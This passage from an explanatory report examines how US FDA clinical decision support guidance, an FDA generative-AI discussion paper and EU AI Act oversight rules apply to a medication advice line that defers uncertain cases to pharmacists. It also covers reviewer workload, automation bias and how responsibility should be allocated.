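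In the United States, Congress decided in 2016 that some decision-support software is not a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, interprets the four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines, and must support recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software. The guidance is not legally binding, although the conditions themselves are.

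The medication line fails the third condition because it sends recommendations to patients. That makes it a device under the FDA's interpretation, though the agency chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk software. If every draft went to a pharmacist instead, the line might qualify for the exemption. Drafts about urgent decisions would still fail the fourth condition, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for them. The agency argues that time pressure increases automation bias, citing a single 2004 conference paper. The more recent trials with physicians and radiologists support its concern about automation bias in general, but they did not test the effect of urgency.

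The guidance comes closest to addressing case-level uncertainty when it recommends that software show the professional relevant "knowns/unknowns" about the patient, such as missing or corrupted data. For the ibuprofen patient, the screen might read "no kidney test on record". This would help a pharmacist more than a confidence score of 0.75 because it identifies what to check. But the FDA lets developers use other approaches and does not ask that software defer when data are missing.

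The August discussion paper goes further. Innolitics reports that one of the paper's ten proposed areas of testing is "calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral", where false confidence would count as a safety failure. Another would test for both too little and too much escalation, and sending every patient to an emergency department would count as harm. But the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the agency accepted comments until 19 October and received hundreds. Formal policy could take several months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

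### Responsibility after a handover

Once the system defers a question, a named person should accept it. Until someone does, the patient is waiting and no particular person is responsible for the question. The medication line could alert a duty manager whenever a question goes unaccepted for too long.

The person who accepts the case also needs enough time for it. If one pharmacist received all 300 deferred questions in an eight-hour day, each would get 96 seconds instead of the ten minutes it needs. The pharmacist also needs the patient's records, the reason for the deferral and a list of missing facts. They must be free to reject the draft, telephone the patient or pass the case to a doctor without needing a manager's permission or being penalised for working slowly. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, notes that Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires organisations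 using high-risk systems to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, but an overseer with all three would still need enough time for each case.

A clinic can test whether reviewers are able to disagree with the system by checking how often they change its drafts. If pharmacists saw the 100 low-band drafts, 25 of them wrong, and changed only ten, at least 15 wrong answers would still reach patients. The clinic should then find out whether the pharmacists were too rushed, lacked information or felt unable to overrule the system. A high rate of changes would not prove that review was working, because some changes could replace right answers with wrong ones.

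Critics of human oversight argue that it can shift blame without reducing harm. An organisation can buy a system, set the workload and then hold the reviewer responsible for missing an error. In the extradition case with invented citations, the Crown Prosecution Service mainly blamed the lack of checking. That was reasonable, because lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file. Blaming a pharmacist who has 96 seconds per question would be much less fair. Studies of automation bias support the criticism by showing that even trained reviewers follow wrong advice. Article 14 does not resolve the problem, because it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch.

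Removing the reviewer would not remove the errors. In the clinic example, pharmacists cut the low band's errors from 25 a day to four, and the physicians in the dermatology experiment corrected far more mistakes than they introduced. These results justify human review when reviewers have good working conditions, but they do not justify adding a person merely to sign off on the output. If rushing raised the pharmacists' error rate above 23.5%, deferring the low band would no longer be worthwhile, and the handover would mainly give the clinic someone to blame.

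Each party should be responsible for what it controls. The clinic decides the threshold and the staffing, so it should answer for harm that either causes. The supplier should answer for changing the model without notice. The pharmacist should answer for a decision that they had the time, information and power to make well. When a deferred case goes wrong, an investigator should look at how many other cases the pharmacist had that day before judging the reply.
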